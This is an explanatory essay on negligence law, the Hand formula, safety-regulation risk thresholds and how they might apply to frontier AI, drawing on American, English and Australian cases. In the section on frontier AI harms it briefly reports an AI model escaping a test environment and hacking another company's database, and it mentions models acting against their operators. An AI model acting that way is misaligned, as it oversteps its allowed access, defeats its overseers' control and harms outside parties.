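# Legal reasonableness and acceptable risk in frontier AI deployment

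## What negligence law and risk thresholds are

Negligence is the civil wrong of harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, defined by likelihood and severity, above which an activity may not go ahead. Judges developed negligence law case by case, while most risk thresholds come from the regulators of aircraft, nuclear power stations and chemical plants. Lawyers and policymakers now look to both for help with the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each new release exposes members of the public to some risk they did not choose.

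### The elements of negligence

A person who sues in negligence (the claimant) must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates these elements with a hypothetical case. Researchers at an AI company test a new model by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines around the world and destroys a good deal of property. The owner of one of the machines sues.

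Duty is easy to establish here, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The company owes this duty to anyone its work foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. The duty is much narrower for emotional injury and purely financial loss. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a carelessly built AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, where the developer may not be liable to the customer in negligence under existing American doctrine.

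The second element, breach, is a failure to take reasonable care. The court compares what the company did with what a reasonable person in its position would have done, given what anyone could have known at the time. American judges often weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent, a test called the Hand formula. Courts also look at statutes and industry practice. If other laboratories test computer worms on machines with no network connection and this company did not, that counts heavily against it. Courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care.

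To establish causation, the owner must show that the damage would not have happened but for the company's carelessness. If the worm would have escaped even the best containment available, the claim fails, however sloppy the company's containment was. Courts also tend to refuse compensation for unforeseeable harm, though van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable". The owner must also have suffered damage. If the worm had stayed inside the test environment, nobody could have sued over the test, even if only luck had kept it there.

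English lawyers expect these ordinary elements to govern much AI litigation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose statements explain how the common law is likely to treat new technology, published its view in 2026 as Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Taskforce saw no practical difficulty in applying the normal principles to AI in many cases. It thought careless users and the makers of narrowly targeted applications were more likely to be liable than the developers of general-purpose models, at least where the harm comes from a use that was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. This view somewhat favours frontier developers, but how much it protects them depends largely on which uses count as unforeseeable.

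### Fault and strict liability

Negligence is liability for fault. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably join the list, but judges are reluctant to lengthen it. Parts of American product liability law are also strict, but no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only liability in tort (the law of civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers today.

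Many legal scholars would prefer strict liability for AI. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose methods few outsiders understand. Strict liability also influences how much of a risky activity people do, which negligence tends not to. The standard example is a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because the view is nicer. The extra miles put other people at more risk, but the driver is not negligent if they drive carefully. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for every accident, careless or not, and so would have a reason to take the short route.

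Ramakrishnan defends negligence mainly on the grounds that developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. A model that finds flaws in software helps many people who never pay its developer. If the developer must pay for all the harm that attackers do with the same ability, it may withhold the ability from everyone. A court applying negligence can count those benefits when it decides what care was reasonable. The argument is good for abilities that defenders need as much as attackers do, but weaker where the public benefit is small and the possible harm is enormous.

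### Before harm and after it

A civil claim for damages comes after the injury, whether the standard is fault or strict liability. A legislature can instead impose a safety duty that officials enforce before anyone is hurt. Britain's main example is the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which requires employers and others to protect people from the risks of their work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers know this standard as ALARP, for risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

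The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces much of the Act, sends inspectors into workplaces. They can serve an improvement notice, which obliges a business to change something, or a prohibition notice, which stops a dangerous activity. Ignoring either is a crime. Some hazardous activities need the regulator's consent before they start. Elliott and Appleby explain in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that the main duties carry criminal rather than civil sanctions. HSE reports more than 300 convictions from its prosecutions in 2024/25, and courts can impose unlimited fines or up to two years in prison. A prosecution does not require an injury. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the regulator makes decisions, notes a ruling that "risk" in section 3 of the Act means the possibility of danger, not actual danger.

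The two systems also place the burden of proof differently. In negligence the claimant must prove the breach, whereas under section 40 of the 1974 Act the accused must prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". This difference could decide a case about AI, because developers hold most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes to narrow it by changing negligence law. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, the claimant could reach a jury with no further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would then have to prove that it had been careful.

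Van der Merwe and colleagues point out two advantages of liability after the event. Courts can judge each case on its facts while regulators struggle to keep their rules up to date, and an industry will find fifty state court systems harder to capture than one agency. They still regard tort as a supplement to regulation. Ramakrishnan adds a concern that better doctrine would not remove. A developer that looks hard for dangers in its own model and records what it finds is producing evidence for future claimants, so the threat of liability may discourage the research everyone else relies on to learn what the dangers are.

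### Risk, and the risk that remains

Safety regulators use "risk" more strictly than people do in ordinary speech. HSE distinguishes a hazard, which is something's potential to do harm, from a risk, which is the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a particular way. A tank of flammable liquid is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how people store the liquid and who lives nearby. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and a risk threshold needs both.

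Regulators also distinguish individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills a particular person, real or hypothetical. Societal risk is the chance that a single event kills many people. Suppose 10,000 people live around a chemical works and each has a one-in-a-million chance every year of dying because of it. That could mean one death per century on average, in separate small accidents. It could also mean a one-in-a-million chance each year of an explosion that kills all 10,000. Individual risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases, but most people would not regard them as equally safe. An AI developer could likewise create a very serious societal risk while exposing each person in the world to only a tiny individual risk.

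Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. It is almost never zero, so someone has to decide whether it is small enough.

### Limits on risk and rules about precautions

A regulator can make that decision by setting a limit on the residual risk. American aviation guidance, which Koessler and colleagues cite, sets a very strict limit. The probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulator can instead set no limit on the total risk and make a rule about which precautions people must take, such as every precaution whose cost is not out of proportion to the risk it removes. Negligence and ALARP are both essentially rules about precautions.

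Negligence law and risk thresholds can give opposite answers. If a factory has fitted every safety device worth its price but its workers still face a one-in-fifty chance of death each year, it has met the legal standard for precautions, yet its risk exceeds any plausible threshold. A large factory where the annual chance is one in two million is comfortably within the limits regulators commonly use, but its owner may still be negligent for leaving off a £20 guard that would halve the risk.

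In HSE's account, limits rest on equity, the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so a risk above the limit is unacceptable whatever benefits the activity brings. Comparisons of costs with benefits rest on utility. HSE recognised that these comparisons set no upper bound on risk, yet society rejects some risks because harm is too likely and others because the consequences would be too extreme "however small the likelihood". But limits can lead regulators to focus on unrealistic worst cases and so to spend a great deal to prevent very little. HSE therefore used both, with a ceiling above which an activity normally may not continue and a duty to keep reducing risk below it.

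Strict liability does not set a ceiling on risk either. A company must pay for any harm its residual risk causes, but if its profits are large enough, it may lawfully keep operating and paying for the harm.

AI companies have mostly written a third kind of rule, the capability threshold, which requires extra safeguards or a halt once a model has a specified ability. It serves as a proxy for a limit on risk, because developers can test a model's abilities far more reliably than they can estimate how many people it will hurt.

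### The harms at issue in frontier AI

The debate centers on three severe harms. First, a model may help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Ramakrishnan notes that in June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Second, a model may make large cyberattacks on public infrastructure much easier. Anthropic held back a powerful model from public release in April 2026 because of this danger. Third, a model may act against its operators' intentions. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database, about two years after van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined their escaping worm.

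The law has trouble with the catastrophic versions of these harms partly because there is no accident record. HSE could use recorded deaths to put the British public's yearly risk of dying from the domestic use of gas at 1 in 1,510,000, but no such record exists for pandemics that began with advice from an AI model. Estimates have to come from modelling and expert judgement, which Koessler and colleagues consider less reliable, especially for events that are improbable and very large. Companies also know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. Experts therefore dispute the probabilities, and a company that must stay below a threshold has an incentive to favour a low estimate.

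The losses may also be too large for anyone to compensate. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion and a possible catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, each leaving a smaller chance of catastrophe than the one before. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from those figures.

| Spending on safety | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage to everyone | Expected loss to the developer if always liable |
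|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is a fortieth of the real one. Under strict liability, it does best by spending $10 million, for a total expected cost of $60 million; the next programme would bring that total to $75 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can improve on this. If courts accept the $50 million programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it owes nothing more, so its total cost is $50 million, less than the $60 million it would expect from spending $10 million.

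The same figures show the limit of this incentive. The $200 million programme would prevent a further $800 million of expected damage for an extra $150 million. But even if courts required it, a developer that considered only its own finances would still spend $10 million and accept the risk. An official who can forbid the release does not have this problem, but still needs a standard for deciding. Judges and safety regulators developed their standards for accidents that people could mostly imagine in advance and often count. Can those standards be used to decide how much AI risk is acceptable, and who must prove it?

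## American courts weigh the cost of precaution against expected harm, from 1932

American judges defined reasonable care mostly in ordinary accident cases, and two of the most influential involve barges. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a harbour of refuge, around midnight on March 8 in fair weather. The next day they met a gale near Atlantic City, and the last barge in each tow sank.

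The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tugs on the same route had sheltered at the breakwater, and the three of their masters who testified had all received a forecast. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their masters' private radio sets, which did not work. No statute required such tugs to carry a receiver, so the owners of the coal had to argue that any properly equipped tug would have had one.

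In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Coxe (1931) found at trial that radio was almost universal on coastwise tugs. One master had put the figure at 90 per cent. The tugs' owner appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Judge Learned Hand (1932) reached the same result there, although he thought that only one company supplied its tugs with radios and that there was no general custom of doing so. An adequate set cost little and gave the barges a great deal of protection. Hand reasoned that common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

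Hand did not need to go so far, because some tugs had radios and others did not, so the owner had no custom to rely on. He also formally based liability on the tugs being unseaworthy (unfit for the voyage) rather than on negligence. Lawyers nonetheless cite the case for the general rule that following industry custom is some evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence.

### The barge and the formula

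Fifteen years later, Hand expressed the comparison as algebra in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). On January 4, 1944, the tug *Carroll* was moving barges in New York Harbor. Two men from the tug badly adjusted the lines holding a row of six barges to a pier. The row broke loose and one barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, the man employed to look after the barge, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon. The *Anna C* tipped over, lost its cargo of flour and sank.

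The barge's owner, the Conners Company, wanted its losses back from the businesses behind the tug. They replied that Conners was partly to blame because its bargee was missing. So the most famous test of a defendant's negligence comes from a dispute about the carelessness of a victim. Hand reasoned that every vessel sometimes breaks from her moorings and endangers others, and that the owner's duty to guard against this depends on three variables: the probability that she will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precautions is liable if

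B < P × L

Suppose a precaution would remove a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $1,000, so leaving out the precaution is negligent if it costs $500 but not if it costs $1,500.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm, or in a crowded harbour where tugs keep shifting the barges, but that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The January days were short and the wartime harbour was hectic, so Conners could have expected that somebody might handle the lines carelessly. The court held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless he had an excuse for being away. Hand took this bargee's invented story as evidence that he had no excuse, and Conners had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether a bargee had to be aboard at night, and thought custom might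 decide it.

### Adding precautions one at a time

Richard Posner, then a law professor at the University of Chicago and later a federal judge, did most to make the formula famous. From 1972 he argued that it expressed an economic idea of negligence that courts had long applied without saying so. Economists read the formula slightly differently from its wording. Weil explains in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that precautions seldom remove a risk entirely, so P has to mean the amount by which a precaution reduces the probability of harm. A $2,000 alarm that cuts the yearly chance of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 3.9% reduces the expected loss by $100, so nobody should have to buy it, even though the expected loss without it is $4,000.

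The marginal Hand formula applies this comparison to each precaution in turn. An owner must keep adding precautions as long as the next one costs less than the additional expected loss it prevents. The following table uses invented figures for a barge whose loss would cost all parties a total of $100,000.

| Precautions | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of loss | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
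|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Daily check of the lines | $1,000 | 4% | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Daily check, bargee by day | $3,000 | 1.5% | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| Daily check, bargees day and night | $8,000 | 0.5% | $500 | $8,500 |

A court that compared the complete set of precautions with doing nothing would find that spending $8,000 reduces expected harm by $9,500, and would hold the owner negligent for not having bargees aboard day and night. On the marginal version, the daily check is worth having ($1,000 to save $6,000) and so is the daytime bargee ($2,000 to save $2,500), but the owner can leave out the night shifts, which cost another $5,000 and save only $1,000. Economists prefer the marginal version because it picks the row with the lowest total cost. Judging the precautions together justifies the night shifts only because the daily check saves so much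 more than it costs.

### A risk with no ceiling

The owner who follows the marginal formula still leaves an expected loss of $1,500 a year, and pays nothing if the barge sinks and damages someone else's property. The formula sets no limit on this remaining expected loss. If the only available precaution cost $12,000, the owner could lawfully do nothing and run a 10% chance of disaster every year.

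The remainder can also grow as the stakes rise. Weil imagines precautions bought in steps of $100, each of which reduces the risk by less than the one before. On the curve Weil uses, an injury of about $341 is just large enough to justify the first step, which leaves an expected loss of about $241. An injury of about $6,795 justifies ten steps, or $1,000 of precautions, but leaves an expected loss of about $2,049. Whoever runs the more dangerous activity has to take more precautions, and its victims still bear over eight times as much uncompensated risk. This result depends on the shape of the curve. If every $100 removed the same proportion of the remaining risk, the remainder would stay constant however severe the injury, once the injury was severe enough to justify any precaution. Weil argues that courts have no reason to expect real risks to follow that pattern.

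Arguably, one further precaution is always available, which is not to do the activity at all. Its burden is the benefit the activity would have brought. If a barge earns its owner $6,000 a year but still exposes other people to $7,000 of expected harm after every worthwhile precaution, the algebra implies that the owner should take it out of service.

Courts rarely ask whether an activity is worth the risk it poses to others. They will say that a driver who knows they are prone to seizures should not have been driving, because the danger is obvious and specific to that driver. They do not ask whether an ordinary careful driver's trip was worth the risk to pedestrians because, as Weil notes, they would have to put a value on what the trip meant to the driver. Posner accepted the same limit for business. He wrote that the formula, followed literally, would require courts to compare whole industries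 and consider, for example, whether canals would be a safer alternative to railways. He did not expect courts to attempt this.

Economists distinguish the level of care, which negligence law regulates, from the level of activity, which it mostly leaves alone, as with the truck driver's choice of the scenic route. Weil adds that negligence law also rarely covers the choice of vehicle. A heavy SUV is more likely than a small car to kill a pedestrian it hits, yet courts expect much the same precautions of both drivers. Similarly, a court can readily ask whether a company should have tested an AI model more, but much less readily whether it should have released the model at all.

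The rule can also produce too little activity. Weil takes an example from David Gilo and Ehud Guttel, in which a factory can remove all its pollution by raising its smokestack for $120. At low output it earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm, so it need not raise the stack and keeps the whole $1,000. At high output it earns $1,100 and does $130 of harm, so it must raise the stack and keeps $980. The factory therefore chooses low output, although high output with the taller stack would have been $90 better once the neighbours' losses are counted.

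Even the incentive to take care depends on how accurately courts assign liability. Suppose a $900 precaution would prevent a 1% chance of a $100,000 injury, an expected saving of $1,000. A company that cares only about its own money will pay for the precaution only if it thinks a court would hold it liable more than nine times out of ten. Weil doubts that courts are that accurate. Companies sure of being caught out by small errors may instead overspend on care, because a little extra protects them from a mistaken verdict.

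### How far the formula is law

Most American tort law is state law, and no federal statute defines negligence for all of it. The closest thing to a common text is the Restatement of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, summarises the rules. Courts often follow it but do not have to. The first edition (1934) treated a risk as unreasonable if it outweighed "what the law regards as the utility of the act", and the second (1965) kept this language. This is a balancing test, but the words "what the law regards as" let a court give little weight to benefits it thinks unworthy.

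The Third Restatement, whose general provisions on negligence appeared in 2010, instead defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. It lists the primary factors to consider as the foreseeable likelihood of harm (P), its foreseeable severity (L) and the burden of precautions that would reduce the risk (B). These factors guide a court's judgement about reasonable care but don't decide the question, as the Hand formula would if a court could put values on its terms.

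Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, and other states use similar wording. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, reports that, with one very limited exception, standard jury instructions leave out any weighing of total risks against total benefits. Hand did not have to explain his formula to a jury in *Carroll Towing*, because it was a maritime case and judges decide those alone.

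Wright also counted citations of *Carroll Towing*, which many American law students know but most American judges seem to have little need for. Up to July 2002, the US Supreme Court had cited it once, in passing. The federal appeals courts had cited it 57 times, including 25 by the Seventh Circuit after Posner became a judge there. All the state courts together had cited it 49 times.

### What the critics and the economists disagree about

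Wright makes a damaging historical case against the formula. Hand was a federal judge for over fifty years but mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949. On Wright's reading, he never used it to decide whether anyone had been negligent. In the last opinion, *Moisan v. Loftus*, about a truck that skidded on ice, Hand wrote that the probabilities and injuries could not be measured and called attempts to do so "illusory". He thought the equation might at most help a court see which factor mattered in a particular case.

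Wright argues that the formula does not explain *Carroll Towing* either. Hand would not have found Conners negligent if the bargee had had a genuine excuse for being absent, apparently without asking whether the excuse outweighed the risk. In 1949 the same court considered a very similar case, in which a railway float with nobody aboard had broken loose in New York. It found no negligence, partly because floats did not customarily carry an attendant, and it did not mention the formula.

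He thinks courts care about who is putting whom at risk, and for whose benefit. People may not impose a substantial risk on strangers merely for their own gain, even if the gain exceeds the expected harm. But a bystander who runs into a burning building may be taking a risk greater than the chance of saving anyone, and courts do not consider the rescuer careless unless the attempt was foolhardy. The Hand formula has trouble with both cases because it adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are.

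Gregory Keating argues on moral grounds that death or a crippling injury is a different kind of burden from a loss of profit, and that many small savings spread over many people should not outweigh it. He concludes that those who impose a significant risk of grave injury should take all feasible precautions, even those that cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent. In *Sleight of Hand*, Benjamin Zipursky focuses more on what the word "negligence" means. He argues that several basic features of the law contradict the claim that the Hand formula captures this meaning, and he starts instead from ordinary care, the concept judges actually use when instructing juries.

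Posner and the economist William Landes conceded that few decisions contain the algebra, but maintained that courts had long used something like it. They cited cases such as *Nussbaum v. Lacapo*, in which a golfer's stray ball hit someone outside the course. The court held the golfer not liable, remarking that even professionals sometimes slice. Landes and Posner took this to mean that an accident was very improbable and that avoiding it would have been very burdensome. Saul Levmore likewise considers the formula older than Hand and close to a statement of tort law's dominant principle.

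Weil criticises the formula for other reasons but offers a better defence of it. Weil argues that a reasonable person would not spend more on avoiding a danger to themselves than avoiding it was worth, and would not be much more cautious on behalf of others. Any test based on this person must therefore involve some balancing, which the vaguer tests can be seen as roughly approximating. Weil also replies that efficiency properly includes anything people would give something up to have, even if it is hard to price.

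This answers the complaint that the formula counts only money, but it does not answer Keating's, because it still adds up what everyone would pay. The claim that judges balance implicitly is also hard to test, because judges almost never give figures and an opinion that stresses a low probability fits several theories. The Third Restatement suggests the modest conclusion that courts regularly treat P, L and B as relevant, and that nobody has shown that an inequality between them usually decides the case. A defendant whose calculation shows that B exceeded PL therefore has an argument, but cannot count on it as a defence.

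### Juries and companies that did the calculation

Such a calculation may even hurt the defendant. The notorious example is the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. In the main civil case, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the driver died and a thirteen-year-old passenger suffered severe burns. In 1978 the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

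In 1973, Ford wrote a cost-benefit analysis for the federal safety regulator that included an $11 figure. It covered fuel leaks in rollovers across 12.5 million American cars and light trucks. The *Grimshaw* jury did not see this analysis, but it heard other evidence that Ford knew of cheap improvements to the Pinto's tank and put them off to save money. This differs from the popular version, which MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* repeats, that Ford rejected an $11 improvement to each Pinto after a cost-benefit analysis.

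The 1973 analysis is still a good example of Hand's test. Ford put the cost of the improvement at $137 million. It valued the benefit, avoiding 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles, at $49.5 million, using the regulator's figure of $200,000 per death. On those numbers B is far larger than PL, so leaving the vehicles alone is reasonable. However, the result depends heavily on the value assigned to a death. With everything else unchanged, the improvement would have been worth making if that value were more than about $690,000.

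W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies how people value risks to life, suspected that juries punish companies for making such calculations at all. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu, in part because the company had compared the costs of design changes with the risk of fire. In another case, a six-year-old boy died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. A better latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later threw out. Viscusi thought jurors in such cases were likely to compare the 50 cents with one child's death, when they should have compared the cost for every vehicle with all the harm the change could be expected to prevent.

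Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave scenarios about car accidents to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost, even when its analysis was as sound as those government regulators use. They also awarded larger amounts when the company had placed a higher value on safety. Viscusi attributes the larger awards to anchoring, meaning that people started from the company's own figure and awarded more when it was higher.

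These were individual responses to short written cases, so the award sizes should not be taken as forecasts of real verdicts. The direction of the effect is better supported. In a second set of experiments, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, although the amounts varied with how the analysis was presented at trial. Model jury instructions did not correct this, because the jurors were unwilling or unable to follow them.

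Viscusi treats all this as error. In his view, a sound analysis showing that an improvement was not worth its cost should defeat claims for both negligence and punitive damages. Wright would call much of the same behaviour ordinary morality, since the company knowingly exposed other people to danger for its own benefit. Either way, a company has a reason to avoid writing down the comparison that the Hand formula is supposed to encourage. For AI developers, this adds to Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages research into a model's dangers.

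Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, reports that the mock jurors also misapplied the negligence rules. Their errors were especially large when the probability of an accident was low and the loss was great, as with catastrophic risks. A sample of state judges was less prone than the jurors to mistaken beliefs about risk and less inclined to think that the only acceptable risk is zero.

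## Courts decide which remote risks may be ignored, from 1951

English judges addressed the same problem as Hand without using his formula, and their leading case arose from a cricket match. On 9 August 1947, a batsman hit a ball out of the Cheetham Cricket Club's ground and it struck Bessie Stone, who was standing outside her house in Beckenham Road, Manchester. The ball had travelled nearly 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top, because of the slope, was about 17 feet above the pitch. Two people who had been club members for more than thirty years called the hit altogether exceptional. Balls had reached the road only about six times before, over a period that one judge put at 38 years and a later court at 28.

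Miss Stone sued the club and won in the Court of Appeal, but lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). Lord Porter accepted that the club knew a ball might leave the ground and hit someone. He held that a remote possibility of injury was not enough for liability, since otherwise nobody could safely drive a car. There had to be "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it".

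Lord Reid agreed about the result but framed the test as whether the risk was so small that a reasonable person, thinking about safety, would have done nothing about it. That person would consider how likely the ball was to hit someone and how badly it might hurt them. Lord Reid did not think it right to consider how difficult the precautions would be, whereas the Hand formula always counts that burden. If a club could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, he said, it should not play there at all.

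The case was unusual in other ways. According to the historical article *Six and out?*, written fifty years later, the club had no liability insurance, contrary to usual practice, and the Lords gave great weight to the importance of cricket. Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reports that the English High Court nevertheless reaffirmed the decision in November 2020, after a lower court had tried to distinguish it.

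### Severity and purpose

The Lords had already decided that the severity of a possible injury counts. Edward Paris, a council garage hand in east London, was blind in one eye. In May 1947 he struck a bolt with a steel hammer, and a chip of metal flew into his good eye and blinded it. The council had not given him goggles. One witness had visited repair shops for 37 years and never seen a mechanic wear them for such work.

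In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), the House of Lords voted three to two to restore a trial judge's finding of negligence against the employer of Paris, a garage mechanic with one bad eye. The Court of Appeal had thought the eye irrelevant because it made an accident more serious but no more likely. Even Lord Simonds, who dissented from the result, saw no logical reason to ignore the gravity of the injury. In Hand's terms, the probability of an accident (P) and the burden of precautions (B) were the same for every mechanic, but the loss (L) was much larger for Paris. An employer might therefore have a duty to provide goggles to him but not to his coworkers.

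In a case brought by an injured fireman, William Watt, the court added the purpose of the activity to the comparison. In July 1951 a woman was trapped under a heavy vehicle a few hundred yards from Watford fire station. The only vehicle fitted to carry the station's lifting jack was out on other work. The officer in charge had his men put the jack, which weighed between two and three hundredweight, on a flat lorry that had nothing to tie it to. The driver braked suddenly, and the jack slid and badly injured Watt's leg. Watt's lawyer argued that the officer should have called the station at St Albans, seven miles away, which would have taken about ten minutes longer.

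The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954). Lord Justice Singleton quoted an earlier judge's remark that there would be fewer accidents if no train went faster than five miles an hour, but national life would slow down intolerably. Lord Justice Denning said a court must balance the risk against the end to be achieved as well as the burden of precautions. He added that Watt would certainly have won if a business had taken the same risk without an emergency, because making a profit was "very different from the human end to save life or limb". Denning thought some purposes could justify risks that others could not, a distinction missing from the Hand formula. Parliament later put part of this idea into the Compensation Act 2006, which lets English courts consider whether requiring a precaution might prevent a desirable activity.

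### Small risks that are easy to remove

Lord Reid later explained, in a case about an oil spill, that *Bolton* does not allow people to ignore a risk merely because it is small. On 30 October 1951, engineers on the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil overflow into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two other ships. The wharf's manager stopped the welding, but restarted it after being advised that it was safe. Two days after the spill, the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal landed on something flammable floating in it, and the fire damaged the wharf and both ships.

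The wharf's owners sued first and lost in 1961, in *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*. The trial judge had found that the ship's engineers could not have been expected to know that this oil would burn on water. It was hard for the owners to argue otherwise, because if the engineers should have foreseen a fire, perhaps the owners' manager should have too, and in New South Wales at that time a claimant who was partly to blame recovered nothing.

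The owners of the two ships did not have this problem and brought different evidence. This time the judge found that the engineers would have recognised that fire was possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances. He still thought it too remote to be reasonably foreseeable. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, disagreed in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1967), with Lord Reid giving its opinion.

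Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person neglects even a very small risk only for "some valid reason", such as the considerable expense of removing it. The cricket club had such a reason, but the ship's engineers did not, because discharging the oil was an offence and wasted money, and an alert engineer could have stopped it early on. No fixed probability therefore determines when someone must act on a risk. If prevention costs nothing, they must act on any real risk, meaning one that a reasonable person would not dismiss as far-fetched.

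The High Court of Australia made this into a general test in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980). An inexperienced water-skier took "deep water" signs to mean that the lake in front of them was deep. It was shallow, and his fall left him quadriplegic. The court upheld a jury's verdict in his favour by four to one. Justice Mason divided breach into two steps. The first step is to ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk of injury. Even an extremely unlikely risk can be foreseeable, as long as it is not "far-fetched or fanciful". The second step is to ask what a reasonable person would have done about the risk, considering its magnitude and probability, the expense and inconvenience of precautions, and any conflicting responsibilities.

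Most of the analysis happens in the second step, as the High Court of Australia's *Roads and Traffic Authority of NSW v Dederer* (2007) illustrates. A boy had seriously injured himself by diving from a road bridge into shallow water, despite signs forbidding it. Mondaq's *High Court confirms that a defendant need only exercise reasonable care* puts the estimated cost of two further precautions at $108,072 for a cap that would make the handrail harder to stand on and $150,000 for fencing. The risk had not materialised in the previous forty years, and the court found no breach.

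A cheap precaution is not automatically necessary either. In the High Court of Australia's *Vairy v Wyong Shire Council* (2005), a man sued after he was injured diving from a popular rock platform where the council had put up no warning. He lost by four to three. Chief Justice Gleeson and Justice Kirby, who would have found for him, still rejected any test that simply compared the price of a sign with the severity of the injury. They observed that a ski resort that marked every hazard would make its signs the greatest danger on the slopes, and that if the council had to do the same on 27 kilometres of coast, nobody would take much notice of the signs.

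### Two readings of *Bolton v Stone*

These cases can all be read as applying a looser version of Hand's test, in which judges weigh a risk of any size against the cost of avoiding it and the value of the activity. They can also be read as allowing this weighing only for small risks, so that anyone who creates a substantial risk to other people must remove it or stop the activity, whatever the cost. Ernest Weinrib, a Canadian legal theorist, defends a version of the second reading in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995).

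An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose a cricket club expects to cause one £50,000 injury every 5,000 years, an average of £10 a year, and a higher fence would cost £200 a year. On both readings the club can leave the fence alone. Then a builder puts up houses much closer to the pitch, and the club expects the same injury every five years, an average of £10,000 a year. No fence would help, and moving to another ground would cost £15,000 a year. The club can stay and owes its neighbours nothing if courts balance costs at every level of risk, but it is negligent to go on playing there if there is a ceiling on risk.

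Denning's statement in *Watt* that it is "always a question of balancing the risk against the end" supports the balancing view. So does Justice Mason's list in *Shirt*, which includes expense alongside probability and sets no level of risk at which expense stops mattering. The main support for a ceiling on risk is Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton* that a club should not play at all on a ground where playing creates a substantial risk.

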